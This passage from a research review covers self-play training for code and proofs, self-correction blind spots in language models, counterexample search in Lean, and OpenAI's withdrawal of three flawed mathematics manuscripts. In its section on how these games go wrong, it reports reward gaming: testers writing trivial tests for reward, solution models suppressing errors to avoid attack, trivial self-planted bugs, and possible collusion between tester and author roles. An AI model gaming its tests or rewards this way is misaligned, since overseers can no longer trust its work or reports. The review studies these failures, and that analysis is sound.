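Catching the wrong answers requires other information. The loop needs no reference programs, as Huang and colleagues say, but the author model trains only on programs that pass at least 80% of the official tests. Training on those programs alone might explain part of the gain.

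In one comparison, replacing the trained adversary's inputs with random ones lowered the full system's CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that the adversary helps. But the full system scores 46.7% in the main results, apparently with the same model and number of rounds, and even the untrained model scores 41.7%. The paper doesn't explain why the full system scored only 34.8% in this comparison, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

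### How these games go wrong

When Code-A1's tester was rewarded only for correct tests, it wrote trivial ones, since those were enough to earn the reward. When it was rewarded only for causing failures, it wrote difficult inputs with unreliable answers, and its score fell from 7.1 to 3.9, close to the untrained model's 3.6. When the reference solution supplied the answers, the tester scored even lower (2.4), though the author model trained almost as well. A tester that will later work without a reference solution needs to practice giving the answers itself.

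The model that writes the solutions can also learn to avoid attack without writing better ones. In ACE, its program could catch every error to avoid crashing. Huang and colleagues name this as a risk. The official tests probably limit it, since a program that hides its errors still has to give the right output.

When a model plants bugs for itself to repair, the bugs may be too easy. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a plain prompt led to superficial one-line changes, from which the model learned little.

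The main risk of self-testing is that a model makes the same mistake in a test and in the program being tested. *CoSPlay* (2026), which improves a model's programs and tests together without any training, treats a test that only a few programs pass as suspect, since those programs may share its mistake. It shows the model the test and a program that passed it, and asks for a new test that avoids the mistake they may share. But if most of the programs misread the problem in the same way, the suspect test could be the correct one.

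Wang and colleagues argue that a single model that writes both programs and tests will write weak tests if it can see its own code, because its programs then get more reward. This is plausible, but they never let their one-model version see the code, so they didn't measure it.

Most of these systems prevent agreement on wrong answers by checking against something known to be right. UTRL, which *RM -RF* (2026) describes as another contest between two models, uses reference programs during training, as do UTGen, ATGen, Arbiter and Code-A1. CURE trains on both roles without correct programs, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that it still uses correct tests to label the programs it trains on. Once trained, the testers work without trusted solutions or tests, but training them requires tasks that already have one or the other.

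### Whether one network can escape its own errors

Code-A1's ablations suggest that using separate networks matters less than letting the tester see the code. At the smallest model size, two models scored 57.0 when the tester could see the code and 55.0 when it couldn't. A single model in both roles, also tested without access to the code, scored 55.9. Separating the roles therefore brought no benefit by itself. It may help by making it safe to show the tester the code, but that depends on the untested claim about collusion.

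One network can do well here because the reference solution corrects it. Chauhan and colleagues tested what happens without that correction, using the model they had taught to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model answered its own tasks and trained only on the answers that matched an answer key. The researchers varied the source of the key.

On cases where the two readings differ, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time after three rounds when the key came from its own programs. When the key came from programs by a copy of the model without the misreading, the model was right 23% to 58% of the time, and 88% after six rounds in the one run that continued. This is a best case, because the researchers knew that the copy didn't share the error, while someone choosing a second model for ordinary work doesn't know which errors it shares.

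Even a correct key did little to fix an error that the model made nearly every time. The researchers had also trained the model to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number. The system trained only on tasks that the model got right in one to seven of eight tries, and the model almost always got these tasks wrong in all eight. After six rounds in one run, it still made the mistake 96% of the time. Arbiter's training probably has the same weakness, since there is no successful attempt to reinforce when all sixteen attempts miss a bug.

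Correcting the first misreading also led the model to count the next value above the limit when the limit itself wasn't in the list. One answer, for example, included 17 among the prices "at most 16". In the run that learned fastest, the share of answers on such lists that were too high rose from 7% to 38% in three rounds. The old misreading gives the right answer on these lists, so a test set limited to cases where it fails would have shown only improvement.

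The training data may have encouraged this, since only 4 of 10,924 tasks about "at most" used a list without the limit. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for more tasks with lists that left out the limit, it produced none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. It had learned the misreading from examples that always included the limit, and a copy without that training did write some of the requested tasks. But both versions sometimes changed the task instead, adding that the limit itself doesn't count. This change made the misreading correct, so a key from any other model that followed the new wording would have agreed with it.

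## Counterexamples and self-checking in mathematics and other reasoning

A model that writes a mathematical proof in ordinary language can't test the proof by running it on an input. It can still search for a counterexample, but one exists only if the claim is false.

### False claims and faulty proofs

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone who tried a few dozen cases would probably believe that it always does. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and that one case refutes the claim. Anyone can confirm this without a reference solution by multiplying 41 by 41.

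A true claim can have a faulty proof. Here is one for the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so the sum is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2, which is even. The proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers only an odd number added to itself. Because the claim is true, no pair of odd numbers is a counterexample, so a checker has to find the faulty step in the proof.

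Even when a claim is true, a counterexample can sometimes refute a step in its proof. The proof here assumes that any two odd numbers share the same k, but 3 and 5 don't. If a proof skips a step as "clearly" true, and the step is true but takes ten pages to prove, neither the step nor the claim has a counterexample. The checker has to notice that an argument is missing, which is hard for the same reason that missing code is hard to spot.

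Refuting a claim can also take more than one case. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that AI disproved this in May 2026. Because the conjecture is about growth, no single arrangement of points can refute it. A disproof has to describe larger and larger arrangements and prove that they keep exceeding the conjectured limit.

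### The same error in two places

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. This can happen when most first answers are right, because a model reviewing them has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to fix a mistake.

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". In Tsui's example, the model corrected the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

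The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that GPT-4.1 added to the solution, and 448 problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui tested 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length before answering, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own text) / (share corrected in the user's text).

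A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate is lower for errors in its own text than for errors in the user's. The average was 64.5%, which is not the share of their own errors that the models failed to correct. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28.4% of those in its own text has a blind spot of 64.5%, and so does one that corrects 20% and 7.1%.

The effect extended beyond small open models and mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and the average on logic and object-tracking problems was 62.8%.

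However, the model did not make the errors in the "own text" condition itself. The 64.5% therefore measures the effect of an error's position, and does not capture any misunderstanding that would lead a model both to make an error and to overlook it.

Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some of these catches may have come from the second look alone, because the experiment used only errors that the model had missed the first time.

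At least 89% of these natural errors went uncorrected even when they were presented as someone else's. The model probably didn't know how to correct many of them, and changing the apparent author can't help with those.

### What "Wait" changes

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 11.7% of the time without the extra word and 86.8% with it. With reasoning switched on, it did so 84.3% of the time. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of the planted errors, but didn't start checking on their own.

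Tsui traces this to the models' training examples. In common training sets for chat models, a typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, a typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first of those two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, but the test problems were, so the model seems to have learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical knowledge.

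Some evidence also comes from the internal activity of two small models. Tsui calculated how this activity differed when the same error was in the model's own text instead of the user's. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own errors made it correct more of them. The word "Wait" hardly changed the activity in that direction, so it probably works in some other way.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. That could matter a great deal in ordinary use, as it did when models debugged mostly correct programs with their own tests.

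### Reasoning models still overrate their own work

Tsui found that reasoning models have a small or even negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model corrects slightly more errors in its own text than in the user's. The table compares two Llama models with versions trained on 600,000 examples of reasoning.

| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B version trained on reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B version trained on reasoning |
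|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 49.0% | 45.8% | 11.3% |
| School mathematics with a planted error | 97.1% | 13.4% | 68.9% | −3.1% |
| Errors that models had really made | 88.9% | 0.5% | 31.7% | −5.0% |

The smaller reasoning model still had a blind spot of 49% on the easiest questions. Reducing the blind spot doesn't require reinforcement learning, since the two models in the table learned by imitating written reasoning. Adding "Wait" also brought DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, to 90.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

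This is compatible with the finding that models rate their own code too favourably even when they reason first, because the experiments measure different things. In Self-Correction Bench, the model is in the middle of a reply and nobody has asked it to check anything, so a habit of writing "Wait" can prompt the check it needs. The rating experiments measure how strictly the model judges its finished work when a user asks for a verdict.

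The errors differ too. Most of those in Self-Correction Bench are planted, and a model that checks for them can usually find them. The bias in ratings was strongest when the model had actually written the code, and the mistakes left in a reasoning model's code may be mostly ones its own checks missed.

### Proving that a counterexample works

A computer can check a counterexample if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step of a proof must follow from fixed rules. Older tools, such as Nitpick for the proof system Isabelle and Plausible for Lean, search for counterexamples with random tests or logic solvers, but they have trouble with more abstract mathematics.

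In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models to work together to disprove claims. The first, based on Qwen3 8B, receives a claim and proposes a counterexample in ordinary language. The second, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes a Lean proof that a counterexample exists, using the proposal as a guide.

Few collections of false claims exist, so the researchers made their own by deleting conditions from true theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2", the claim is false, and 2 is the counterexample. This is mutation testing applied to theorems, and it has a similar weakness. Some theorems remain true after losing a condition, just as some mutants behave like the original program. The method produced 575,000 candidate problems from about 322,000 theorems, and nobody knows in advance which candidates have a counterexample.

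Suppose the original theorem says that if H₁(x) and H₂(x) hold, then C(x) holds. After H₁ is gone, a counterexample is an x for which

H₂(x) holds and C(x) does not.

If x is a counterexample to the theorem without H₁, it must violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would guarantee C(x). Training therefore gives partial credit: a Lean proof that the proposed x violates H₁ earns 0.2, and a Lean proof of the full counterexample earns 0.8. For example, if the deleted condition is that x is greater than 2 and the remaining condition is that x is prime, the number 1 earns only the 0.2, because it isn't greater than 2 but isn't prime either. Partial credit lets the models learn from problems they can't yet solve. On a validation set, it raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from about 43% to 49%.

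The researchers then compared the trained pair with nine other models on three benchmarks. The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Where the claims come from | Number of problems | Best other model, one attempt | Trained pair, one attempt | Best other model, nine attempts | Trained pair, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
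| Steps in models' reasoning | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Models' translations of theorems into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

Not every unsolved problem is a failure to find a counterexample, because the benchmarks contain mistakes and a problem that no prover can solve may not have a counterexample. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 61 of the textbook problems in one attempt, but it may have found counterexamples to many more and been unable to write the proofs in Lean. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current ones.

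### Which model improved

With one attempt per problem, the trained pair solved 47% to 74% more problems than the best other model, depending on the benchmark. Part of this lead came from dividing the work between two models, since the pair solved 14.1% of the textbook problems before any training, compared with about 12% for the best other model. Training raised the pair's score to 20.9%, an improvement of about 48%.

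Most of that improvement came from training the prover, the model that writes the proofs. Training only the prover raised the score from 14.1% to 19.1%, while training only the proposer raised it to 15.2%. This suggests that the main difficulty was proving that a counterexample works, rather than thinking of one.

But the two skills are hard to separate here. Lean confirms that a counterexample exists but doesn't check whether the proof used the proposed one, and Li and colleagues say the prover often ignored the proposal. The prover may therefore have learned to find counterexamples itself.

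The paper also contains an example of an error that Lean can't catch. One of its theorems concludes that a certain term of a number sequence is not 523, so a counterexample needs a sequence in which that term is 523. An earlier draft failed to reverse the conclusion and required a sequence in which the term is not 523. A model supplied a sequence with 0 in that position, and the draft labelled the answer correct.

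The corrected paper credits Terry Ding with pointing out an error in its original definition of counterexamples, but does not state whether the training problems contained the same error. Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

### Proof writers and proof checkers

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, and judging them takes expertise. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A second model, or the same model in a fresh session, can do some of the reviewing. The writer produces a proof, the reviewer looks for a flawed step, and the writer tries again if the reviewer finds one.

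Each new attempt at a proof gives the checker another chance to accept a false one. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of false proofs, and the writer has up to 50 attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one false proof. A checker that looks reliable on single proofs can therefore approve a false proof for most of the problems the writer can't solve.

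In practice the checker's mistakes probably aren't independent, just as a model's repeated attempts at a program aren't. If the checker always misses a certain kind of bad argument, the first proof that uses one will pass.

How often models accept their own false proofs is therefore important, but the experiments described so far don't measure it well. In Tsui's experiment, models overlooked at least 89% of their natural errors, but these were errors the same model had already missed once, and a model told to check a proof line by line might catch many more. The self-checking results of Lu and colleagues concern final answers, which can be right even if the reasoning behind them is wrong.

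Using Lean as the checker avoids this problem, because Lean rejects a false step no matter how many times the writer tries. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose formal proofs as a remedy for models' unreliability and report the first large-scale test of the approach on open problems.

Much of the remaining risk is in translating the theorem into Lean. Models increasingly do this themselves, an ability that is changing mathematics, according to a November 2026 headline in Quanta Magazine's series *Transformation*. If a translation leaves out a condition, a model might spend days trying to prove a false statement.

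Searching for counterexamples can catch some of these errors, which is the purpose of the third benchmark in the table. If a theorem is true but its Lean version has a counterexample, the translation must be wrong. This works only when the mistake makes the statement false. A translation that accidentally adds a condition is usually weaker but still true, so it has no counterexample, and a model can prove it without proving the intended theorem.

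### The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting an internal model's progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

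A sign error means that the proof fails, but the theorem may still be true. "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", one of the withdrawn manuscripts, is dated September 18 and concerns a special case of the kind of question covered by the Hodge conjecture. The withdrawn argument does not prove that case.

It isn't clear who found the error. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, doesn't credit anyone. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix. The manuscript's date suggests that the error went unnoticed for more than two weeks before publication and was then found within a day. That timing would fit a discovery by an outside reader, but OpenAI's own checks could also have found the error.

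It is also unclear whether any of the three had a computer-checked proof. The manuscript with the sign error almost certainly didn't have a complete Lean proof of the right statement, because Lean would have rejected the error. The two dependent papers could have had Lean proofs of their own steps and still failed, if those proofs assumed the faulty construction was correct.

The three withdrawals also show why counting papers can be a poor way to count errors. Someone who checked only the new steps in the dependent papers might have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in a construction those papers shared with another manuscript.

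OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Altogether, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, needed a correction or a withdrawal almost immediately. The share with serious errors could be lower, since some of the revisions were minor, or higher, since readers had hardly had time to look at the rest. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising for one error to affect three papers, and that more errors would probably turn up.
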